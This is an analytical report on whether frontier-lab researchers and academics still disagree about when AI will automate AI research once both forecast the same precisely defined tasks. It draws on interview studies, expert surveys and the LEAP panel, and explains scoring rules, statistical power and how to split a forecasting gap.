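# Do AI Lab Researchers and Academics Still Disagree About Automated AI Research When They Forecast the Same Defined Tasks?

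## What does it mean for a forecasting gap to survive a shared definition?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than its makers would set off an "intelligence explosion". Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now use their current models to help build the next ones. People who work in the field disagree about how far this will go and how soon.

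Some of that disagreement is between researchers at companies and those at universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most of those at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automation through step-by-step improvement, while the academics more often named obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. The sample is small and not random, so it shows a pattern but cannot measure its size.

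Lab researchers and academics may also give different forecasts because they are forecasting different things. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where people from labs, government, universities and civil society found it easy to "talk past each other" because they started from different mental models of how automation would proceed. If a lab engineer gives an early date for one event and a professor gives a late date for another, the difference between the dates is weak evidence that they disagree. A gap survives a shared definition to the extent that it remains when both groups forecast the same, precisely described event.

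### Staff, executives and the rest of the industry

"Lab staff" here means researchers and engineers who work at a frontier lab. Two other groups often stand in for them.

Lab executives make their forecasts more publicly than their staff do. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in October 2025 called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. This is a company target as much as a forecast, and Altman raises money on the strength of such targets. His engineers may or may not believe it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that its median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of frontier labs, but this finding doesn't directly show what lab staff expect.

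The other stand-in is the wider industry. In LEAP, the panel Murphy and colleagues run for the Forecasting Research Institute, 76 respondents count as AI industry employees, but only 20 of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Many of the rest work for other model developers or well-funded AI companies, and some of those may know no more about a frontier lab's unreleased systems than a professor does.

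The list of labs varies between studies. Field and colleagues count xAI as a frontier lab and leave out Nvidia, while the five companies that Murphy and colleagues single out include Nvidia but not xAI. The interviewers also grouped four former lab researchers separately from the seven current ones, and the former researchers had mixed views about how clear the path was. LEAP classifies people by their current employer, so a professor who joined a lab last spring counts as industry.

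### One phrase, several events

Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research and development (R&D) roughly by how hard they look to automate, starting with the easiest: engineering, running experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. Someone who predicts that AI will "automate AI research" may mean any one of these tasks or all of them.

Under the loosest definition, automated AI research already exists. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D, and by July 2025 lab staff were already having models write and debug their code. Field and colleagues chose a similarly broad definition, AI systems that "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, so that interviewees would describe their own scenarios unprompted. That suits a study of what people imagine, but it doesn't allow anyone to compare the dates they give.

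A more demanding event is an AI system completing a defined project. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the post also reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

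OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents produce. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions. Researchers have for some time seen choosing research questions as harder to automate than engineering. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), participants judged engineering more automatable than coming up with ideas, and 15 of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction. Two of the 15 said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already produce many ideas.

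The most demanding level of automation is the replacement of every researcher, which no one claims to have achieved. Field and colleagues quote a definition of this kind, stricter than their own, from an essay by D. Eth. It requires AI to be able to substitute for any remote R&D worker at the leading companies.

Company announcements can blur these events even when the company defines its terms. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). Anthropic adopted the scale for its own index, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work for August 2026. On the scale, "leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request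 while a human supervises and approves, but in ordinary English, leading research means deciding its direction. Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at level 5.

As of October 2026, answers to "Has AI automated AI research?" range from "yes, some time ago" to "not at all", and two people who give opposite answers may agree about every event on the ladder.

### Making the event checkable

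Forecasters have three tools against this kind of confusion.

An **operational definition** describes a task or event concretely enough that two people would agree whether it has happened. "AI becomes a real researcher" is too vague to qualify. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an Anthropic staff survey on whether a model "could completely automate a junior ML researcher". That wording is probably too vague as well, because one respondent may think of a junior's coding tickets and another of a person who learns on the job and is senior in three years. One person Field and colleagues interviewed came closer by describing an AI system that trains a 7-billion-parameter model entirely by itself, given careful prompting and very little human help. Two observers could check whether that had happened, though they might disagree about what counts as "very little". For a pilot study described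 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers replaced the vague idea of "acceleration" with a defined event, six years of AI progress (as much as came between 2018 and 2024) happening in two. This is far more precise than "faster", but somebody still has to decide how much progress counts as six years' worth.

**Resolution criteria** are rules, fixed in advance, for judging a forecasting question. They specify what counts, by when, and whose data will be used. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, panelists had to name the year in which at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would first report valuations of $10 billion or more each, in 2025 dollars. The headcount limit and the base year for the dollars are meant to prevent disputes about which companies qualify.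 Without such rules, as Murphy and colleagues point out, forecasters with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right. Forecasters can still misread a question that has these rules, and the LEAP team had to drop one because so many respondents misinterpreted it.

A **proper scoring rule** pays or scores forecasters so that they get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an engineer privately gives an event a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 90% because her colleagues would like to hear it, her expected penalty rises to 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. No other report has a lower expected penalty than 30%.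 Murphy and colleagues tie prizes to rules of this type, whereas many earlier surveys of AI researchers paid people the same whatever they answered. The incentive weakens when the outcome is further away, since a penalty that arrives in 2041 has little influence on a forecast made in 2026.

### Splitting the gap

With a shared, checkable event in hand, the arithmetic is short.

Total gap = part due to definitions + residual gap

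Surviving share = residual gap ÷ total gap

The total gap is the difference between the two groups' forecasts when each uses its own idea of automated AI research. The residual gap is the difference when both answer the same defined question.

In an invented example, lab staff and academics use their own definitions of automated AI research, and lab staff forecast 2029 while academics forecast 2041, a total gap of 12 years. After both groups read a description of one shared task, lab staff forecast 2031 and academics forecast 2034. The residual gap is 3 years, definitions account for the other 9, and the surviving share is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%.

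Lab staff moved their forecasts two years later and academics moved theirs seven years earlier, which accounts for the 9 years. This suggests that lab staff had been picturing something a little easier than the shared task and academics something much harder. Most of the apparent disagreement in this example came from the academics' stricter idea of research.

The share can fall below 0% or above 100%, because loose definitions can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Suppose both groups forecast 2032 under their own definitions, but 2030 and 2040 for a shared task. The total gap is zero and the residual gap is ten years, so the share is undefined.

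### Two traps

The total gap and the residual gap must be measured on the same people. If the total gap comes from interviews with lab staff and professors, and the residual gap from a large panel that used careful definitions, a difference in who was sampled can look like an effect of the definition. Suppose the total gap is the invented 12 years, and the panel's industry group has LEAP's mix, with 20 of its 76 people from leading companies. Assume that the shared definition changes nobody's forecast, and that the other 56 forecast 2041, as academics do. The average industry forecast is then about 2038. The gap falls to roughly 3 years and the surviving share to about 26%, almost exactly the figure in the worked example, even though the definition had no effect. With medians instead of averages, the gap disappears. The assumption about the other 56 is deliberately extreme, but a milder one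 would bias the result in the same direction. The clean design asks each person both questions in one sitting, first in their own terms and then with the shared definition, because people can't set aside a definition once they have read it.

The gap can also shrink merely because the shared task is narrow and easy. Suppose the task is a high score on some coding test, which lab staff expect in 2027 and academics in 2028. The gap is one year and the surviving share is 8%. That does not show near-total agreement, because both groups expect the event too soon for a twelve-year gap to be possible. Counting from 2026, the academics expect to wait twice as long as the lab staff for the coding test, against 1.6 times as long (eight years to five) for the shared task in the worked example. By that measure the two groups disagree more about the easy task, although the gap in years is a third of the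 size.

Forecasting questions are pulled towards easy tasks because the events that are simplest to judge tend to sit low on the ladder or off it. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute designed a LEAP survey to elicit forecasts about AI speeding up its own development. The results it highlighted concern a programming benchmark, the share of junior hires at large technology companies, company valuations per employee and the capacity of data centres. All of these can be checked, but a lab researcher and a professor could agree on every one and still be decades apart on when an AI system will run a research programme. A forecaster interviewed by Field and colleagues saw the same problem in regulatory thresholds, or "red lines": "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. A surviving share is therefore of little use without the task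 it was measured on, and is most useful when that task is high enough on the ladder for the two groups to disagree about it.

### What could explain a residual

If a gap remains after a fair comparison, there are four main candidate explanations. Lab staff may have better information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the companies hold the most telling data on AI's part in AI research, such as internal productivity figures and code logs. The groups may also use different methods, with one extending recent trends and the other starting from decades of failed AI promises. Incentives may affect both groups' forecasts, because labs gain from impressive forecasts while an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion risks, in one interviewee's words, being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Finally, selection may explain the gap,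 if the academics who most believe in rapid automation leave for the labs.

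## How large is the gap when definitions are loose or each side uses its own?

To calculate what share of the gap remains under shared definitions, we need the total gap, measured from forecasts that lab staff and academics made in their own terms at about the same time. The available evidence is patchier. Lab executives have announced dates, and surveys have collected dates from people who publish AI papers. In one study, researchers interviewed both groups without asking anyone to name a year.

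### Dates from the labs

OpenAI's date is March 2028, its target for an automated AI researcher, which would be near the top of the ladder if the system can set its own research questions. Altman gave no probability for that date. A company can set a target that its own engineers expect to miss, so this one doesn't imply that anyone at OpenAI thinks success by then is more likely than not.

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in May 2026 a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could "autonomously build its own successor". The Decoder's report on the same forecast, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026), puts his figure for 2027 at about 30%, so his even-odds date falls in 2028. The event is demanding, because a system that builds its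 successor has to do the engineering, run the experiments and make the decisions in between. But the wording is loose, since "could" may describe one expensive demonstration or a routine ability, and the successor might be far better than the system that built it or only slightly better.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists Clark's forecast among the best evidence that AI progress will accelerate. The paper also lists an August 2025 forecast, in which experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecasters, the event and the date all differ from those behind Clark's 60%, so comparing the two figures doesn't show a wide gap between outsiders and a lab leader,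 or a rapid change of mind. For example, if chips stayed scarce, an AI system could build its own successor without tripling the growth rate of effective compute.

Murphy and colleagues also mix different events when they contrast their panel with lab leaders. The leaders warn of imminent superintelligence, while many of the panel's questions are about narrower events. For example, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous math problems with a $1 million prize. It is hard to say how far short of superintelligence that achievement would fall.

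Altman and Clark are also executives, and public statements from lab staff are a poor substitute for a survey of them. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews in the autumn of 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, gives odds of human extinction, which is a different question from when AI will do AI research. Palisade recruited through its own contacts and acknowledges that its sample has too many safety team members.

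### Dates from published researchers

The largest source for the other side of the comparison is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 and sends to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The rounds use very similar methods, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so differences between their results probably reflect changes in opinion more than in procedure.

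*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey round, which had 2,778 respondents. Its best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Individual answers ranged widely around that average, whereas Clark's forecast comes from one person.

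A second question asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply. The pooled date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for the first question. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the difference, but they point out that only the first question included the assumption about undisrupted science. They also note that the second came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may well lead people to give later dates than thinking about tasks in the abstract.

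The answer format also mattered. Half the respondents gave a year for each fixed probability, and the other half gave a probability for each fixed year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Like the second group, Clark gave a probability for a stated year, so if the effect carries over to him, the format doesn't explain his early date.

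"AI researcher", one of the four occupations, is the survey's closest match to automated AI research. The definition is strict, since machines would have to do the whole job without help and at lower cost. It is the only one of the four occupations whose expected date was earlier in 2023 than in the first survey, in 2016. But the question belongs to the block that produced the late dates, and only 774 people answered that block's final question about all occupations.

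The survey also asked about 39 specific tasks, including some parts of AI research. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, should the lab choose to. One task was for AI to fine-tune an open-source language model (train an already trained model further for some purpose) on its own. The published researchers surveyed gave this at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. OpenAI's leadership also names 2028, but for an AI that can do a researcher's job, of which fine-tuning is a small part.

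Forecasts for concrete tasks were also steadier. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, forecasts for the 32 tasks in both moved one year earlier on average, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier. This is partly because most of the tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their forecasts had less room to move. But it may also be easier to hold a stable opinion about a model that fine-tunes another model than about machines that can do everything.

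Respondents who forecast late dates for full automation did not necessarily dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues described the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

The next round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. The gap between the two questions was still 56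 years, more than eight years after the survey first found it.

The headline dates pool everyone who published at the chosen venues, whoever employs them, so they don't represent academics alone. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the sample probably has too few frontier-lab researchers, because the labs now publish less at those venues. If lab staff do expect faster progress, the pooled dates would be too late as a summary of the whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests a possible bias in the other direction, since expert surveys may contain too many people who chose AI because they were optimistic about it. Forecasts also differed by background within the pool. In all three rounds up to 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from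 North America.

### Both groups in one study

Field and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they interviewed lab staff and academics using the same questions and definitions. About one in seven of the people they invited agreed to take part. The 25 participants were seven current and four former lab researchers, nine academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students), two researchers at big technology companies, a startup founder and two people at non-profits. The academic view in this study therefore comes mostly from people early in their careers, some of whom may yet join a lab.

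They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, the AI safety training programme that funded the study. An academic who has written about self-improving AI is unlikely to be typical. One PhD student said that most AI researchers don't think about the problem at all. A random sample of professors might therefore have been more sceptical or had less to say.

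Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer defined terms as they came up, including the deliberately broad definition of automated AI research. In the first substantive questions, the interviewer asked how the participant expected AI to speed up AI research and how clear the path looked. The interviewer then brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI-driven research leads to superintelligence within a year. Because of this order, the scenario probably had little influence on the first answers about the path, although some participants had already read it.

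Seventeen participants described much the same sequence. AI first speeds up human researchers, mainly by writing code, then takes over parts of the research while people still control the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Participants disagreed about whether small, steady improvements would be enough to reach that last stage. Most current lab staff thought they would, while academics' views varied widely and several expected major obstacles. Participants from other companies and non-profits mostly fell in the middle. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five, and lab staff were among those who raised these limits.

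Some individuals don't fit the pattern. One professor described automated research as an enormous search through the choices that shape a model, such as its training settings, with the results feeding into the next search. He saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Another professor expected humans to become the bottleneck and companies to then try to remove them. A researcher at a frontier lab expected gradual change and objected to the "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement is absent until one day somebody gets it working.

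Two participants said enough about timing to allow a rough comparison. One, at a lab, planned on the assumption that the time horizon of the best models (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) doubles about every four months. He guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away, which at that rate would take 20 months from late summer 2025, until spring 2027. The other, a PhD student, doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of the field, because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. But the student expected AI systems to find significantly more efficient ways of doing pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, within one or two years, so by late 2027 at the latest. Both expected notable progress over roughly the same period, though neither was forecasting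 full automation.

These two are exceptions, because the interview protocol doesn't ask for a date. "Clear path" also describes the kind of work that remains, and someone could see a clear path and still expect the work to take fifteen years. The study therefore found a difference in outlook that can't be converted into a gap in years.

Even the size of the difference in outlook is uncertain. The first author devised the coding categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same themes in the transcripts. To sort participants by their view of the path, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and let it answer "unsure". With seven lab staff and nine academics, moving one person to another category changes the lab group's share by about 14 percentage points or the academic group's by about 11. The pattern is plausible, and participants gave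 reasons for it ranging from workplace culture to who chooses to join a lab, but the study is much better evidence that the divide exists than of its size.

The definition was also so broad that AI already met a loose reading of "meaningfully contribute" when the interviews took place. An academic who foresaw major obstacles must therefore have had something harder in mind than the definition required. Participants probably each interpreted the same wording differently.

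Earlier interview studies tied their questions more closely to particular tasks. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI, asking them to distinguish the tasks that make up AI research and say when AI would be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five researchers about a hypothetical world with full automation, focusing on what would then limit progress. Both studies are useful for understanding the work, but their samples are too small to compare researchers by employer.

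### Subtracting one date from another

The dated forecasts can at least go side by side.

| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | "A legitimate AI researcher" | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | 60% by end of 2028 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI fine-tunes an open-source language model alone | At least 50% by 2028 |
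| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2098 |

If the labs' date is 2028, the gap with published researchers is zero years based on the researchers' forecast for fine-tuning a model, 14 years based on their latest forecast for every task, and 70 years based on their latest forecast for every occupation. The arithmetic is correct in each case, so a writer could show agreement or deep disagreement by choosing which forecast to compare.

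Fourteen years is the most defensible of the three, because a machine that beats people at every task must also beat them at AI research. If respondents were consistent, their date for AI research alone would be 2042 or earlier, so the gap would be at most 14 years. But their answers to two nearly identical questions were 56 years apart, so one can assume little consistency.

The forecasts were also made at different times. The survey's date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds, and Clark made his forecast 17 months after the latest round. If opinion kept moving at the same speed, the survey date would have been about 2036 when Clark made his forecast, and the gap about eight years. This extrapolation is crude, and opinion had moved much faster between the previous pair of rounds, but the delay alone could account for nearly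 half of the 14-year gap.

Excluding industry authors from the survey might make the researchers' date later and widen the gap. Using forecasts from lab staff instead of executives might also make the labs' date later, which would narrow the gap. These data don't allow either correction.

Suppose a careful comparison found that lab staff and academics still differed by three years on one defined task. That would be 21% of a 14-year total gap, 38% of an eight-year gap, and 4% of a 70-year gap. Because the percentage depends so much on the total gap used, it is more informative to compare the two groups' forecasts on identical questions and report the difference for each question in years or percentage points.

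## What happened when a large panel gave industry and academic experts identical questions?

Each month, industry and academic experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, answer the same defined questions. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups gave much the same forecasts in the first three monthly surveys. If that also held for lab staff and professors forecasting automated AI research, differing definitions would explain most of the gap between them. But the finding is limited evidence for this, because few of the panel's industry experts work at frontier labs, the groups are too small to reliably detect a moderate gap, and no question in those surveys was directly about automated AI research.

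### How the panel works

The team wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult about AI, in four groups: computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. For computer scientists, it mainly invited highly cited authors and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. For industry, it listed the main contributors to recent models from about 20 leading developers. It also picked technical staff at random from AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Databricks, Waymo and Anduril, which don't build frontier language models.

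The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys consisted of 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, grouped by current employer. The computer scientists included 41 professors. The industry group consisted of 20 people at leading companies, 21 at other large model developers or well-funded AI firms, and 35 whom the team found by other routes, such as academic papers and recommendations. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

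Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. One question in the first wave was about the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030. Panelists read a definition of the cars that count, a description of the companies running them, and an estimate that these cars provided 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024. They also read that the institute would settle the question using the main ride-hailing companies' financial reports or, failing that, with help from at least three outside experts.

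For each date, panelists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A panelist's 25th percentile is the value they think the true share has a 25% chance of falling below, and the other two work the same way. Together, the percentiles show how sure a panelist is, which can vary widely even among people who give the same 50th percentile. The experts' median answers for 2030 were 8%, 20% and 35%.

Every expert receives about $167 per survey, and the most accurate can win prizes. For a 25th percentile forecast, the scoring rule sets the penalty at 0.75 times the miss if the forecast was too high and 0.25 times the miss if it was too low. If a panelist gives 8% and the true share is 2%, the penalty is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the true share is 14%, the penalty is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. As with the Brier score, panelists do best by reporting what they believe. Prizes complicate this a little, since Murphy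 and colleagues note that large rewards for the top few can tempt people into extreme forecasts.

The shared background data could also make the groups look more alike. A lab engineer and a professor who have both just read "0.27%" start from the same number, and the team acknowledges that giving everyone the same information makes forecasts less independent. Some of the agreement in LEAP may therefore come from shared data rather than shared definitions. The panelists also never forecast using their own definitions first, so nobody can calculate from LEAP how much the shared definitions changed their forecasts.

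### How often the groups differed

The team compared the groups using two calculations, which an invented example can illustrate. Three industry experts forecast that AI will assist 10%, 30% and 50% of working hours in 2030, and three computer scientists forecast 5%, 20% and 40%. Pairing each industry expert with each computer scientist makes nine pairs. The industry forecast is higher in six pairs and lower in three. Cliff's delta is the difference between those counts divided by the number of pairs, (6 − 3) ÷ 9 = 0.33. It would be 0 if neither group tended to give higher forecasts, and 1 if every industry expert gave a higher forecast than every computer scientist.

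The Mann-Whitney test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if employer had nothing to do with the forecasts. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. With these six forecasts, 14 of those ways produce a split of 6 to 3 or more uneven, in either direction, so the probability is 70%. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when this probability is below 5%. Even a 9 to 0 split would have a probability of 10%, so two groups of three could not produce a significant result, however strongly they disagreed.

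Murphy and colleagues applied the test to 68 forecasts from 14 questions, counting each date and each percentile as a separate forecast. They used only questions where it was clear which direction meant more AI progress, so they left out topics such as employment. Comparing the four groups in pairs gave six comparisons per forecast, or 408 in total. The two groups differed significantly in 32 of these (7.8%), compared with about 20 expected by chance.

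The team concluded that the four groups largely expect similar futures. This casts doubt on the common belief that people at AI companies are more optimistic than others about rapid progress, and that economists are more sceptical. The team also cautioned that tests comparing only parts of the expert sample are less likely to detect a real difference.

Experts did differ from other people on the same questions. Experts and the public differed significantly on about 91% of the forecasts, and where they did, the public usually expected less progress. Experts and superforecasters differed on 31%, and superforecasters usually expected less. Neither gap was very large. The average Cliff's delta was only 0.16 between experts and the public and about 0.10 between experts and superforecasters.

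### Disagreement between individuals

Although the groups' forecasts looked similar, individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in forecasts into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose two people's forecasts are centred on 20% and 40%, each with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the centre) of 10 points. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 100 for each person. Each centre is 10 points from their average of 30%, so the variance between the forecasters is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the forecasters' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

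Across the questions where panelists gave a range, LEAP's actual split was close to that, with 49% within forecasters and 51% between them. The typical expert's uncertainty about the answer was about as large as the disagreement among experts.

A person's employer could matter quite a lot and still explain very little of that 51%. If two groups of equal size differ by *d* standard deviations, membership explains *d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4) of the variance between individuals. For half a standard deviation, that is 0.25 ÷ 4.25, or about 6%. At that gap, a random member of the more optimistic group would give a higher forecast than a random member of the other group about 64% of the time. So lab staff and academics could really differ even though most of the disagreement is among people with similar jobs.

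### Why 32 out of 408 is hard to interpret

If the 408 comparisons were independent, the number of significant results would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 around the expected 20. Chance alone would then produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time, which would suggest that the groups differ on something.

But the comparisons overlap heavily. An expert who gives a high 50th percentile for 2030 nearly always gives a high 75th percentile too, and probably a high forecast for 2027. The question about drugs that AI helped to discover covered three percentiles at each of three dates, so it accounts for 9 of the 68 forecasts, or 54 of the 408 comparisons. The six pairs of groups also overlap, so if the industry experts include a few unusually optimistic people, industry will look different from all three other groups.

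In the team's comparison of experts with superforecasters, significant differences clustered by question and date. The two groups differed significantly on all six forecasts about self-driving cars. On the drug question, they differed significantly on all three forecasts for 2040 but on none of the six for earlier dates.

At the opposite extreme, all the forecasts within a question rise and fall together. Four groups allow only three independent contrasts per question, because knowing how three groups differ from the fourth also tells you how they differ from each other. The 14 questions then give 42 independent results, each counted about ten times. The standard deviation of the total is about 14, so the total of 32 is less than one standard deviation above the 20 expected. The truth lies somewhere between these two extremes, so the 32 may be a real excess or ordinary luck.

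The total of 32 significant results also covers all six pairs of groups, and only 68 of the 408 comparisons are between industry experts and computer scientists. If the significant results were spread evenly, about five would be between these two groups, compared with three or four expected by chance. But all 32 could be between them, in which case the two groups would differ significantly on nearly half of their comparisons.

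Counting significant results also ignores the direction of each difference. If industry experts' answers were slightly higher than computer scientists' on 60 of the 68 forecasts, but never significantly, the count for that pair would be zero, even though such a consistent difference would deserve attention. A better test would combine each person's answers into one score for expected progress and compare the two groups' scores. This would take direction into account and avoid counting the same opinion several times.

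### How large a gap could go unnoticed?

A rough formula gives the smallest difference that a comparison will usually detect:

Smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and the standard deviation is that of individual forecasts within a group. "Usually" means 80% of the time, at the 5% significance threshold. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the bell-curve values for the 5% threshold and the 80% rate. The formula is for comparing averages, but it is approximately correct for the Mann-Whitney test, which needs about 5% more people when forecasts follow a bell curve and may need fewer when they are skewed.

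Not everyone on the panel answers every survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists took part in the second wave, along with 60 economists, 97 policy researchers, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The table applies the formula to these numbers. For lab staff and professors, it uses the number who enrolled, which is the best case.

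| Comparison | People | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All experts and the public | 277 and 1,022 | 0.19 |
| All experts and superforecasters | 277 and 58 | 0.40 |
| Industry and computer scientists | 57 and 63 | 0.51 |
| Lab staff and professors | 20 and 41 | 0.76 |

If lab staff and professors took part in the second wave at the same rate as the rest of their groups, only about 15 lab staff and 34 professors answered, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.87. The sample sizes in the table also help explain why experts differed from the public on 91% of forecasts and from each other on 7.8%. Experts probably did differ more from the public than from each other, but a test with 1,299 people can also detect small differences that a test with 120 people would miss.

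The question about working hours illustrates the size of these gaps. The median expert forecast that generative AI will assist 18% of US working hours in 2030. The total standard deviation was 22 percentage points, and 47% of the variance was between forecasters, so the standard deviation between forecasters was about 15 points. A difference of 0.51 standard deviations is therefore about 8 points, and 0.76 is about 11 or 12. If professors expected 18% and lab staff expected 25%, a test with this sample would miss the difference more than half the time.

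A test that finds no significant difference between groups of 20 and 41 people doesn't rule out a gap that would matter to anyone planning for automated research.

Still, the 408 comparisons limit how large the gap between the broad groups can be. If industry experts were half a standard deviation above computer scientists on every forecast, about 54 of that pair's 68 comparisons should have been significant, but only 32 were significant across all six pairs. Even if all 32 came from this pair, the typical gap would be about a third of a standard deviation, or 5 points on the question about working hours. This is decent evidence that people across the AI industry don't have radically different expectations from computer scientists, at least on the subjects of the first three waves.

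The limit is looser for lab staff because they make up only a quarter of the industry group. If they were half a standard deviation ahead of everyone else on the panel, including the rest of the industry group, the industry average would be only about 0.13 standard deviations ahead. That would produce about 34 significant results in the 408 comparisons on average, close to the actual 32. No differences at all would produce 20 on average, but the comparisons overlap, which makes it hard to tell the two cases apart. If lab staff were a full standard deviation ahead, the average would be more than 70, which is hard to reconcile with the result. LEAP is therefore evidence against a very large gap on these questions, but it can't distinguish a moderate gap from none.

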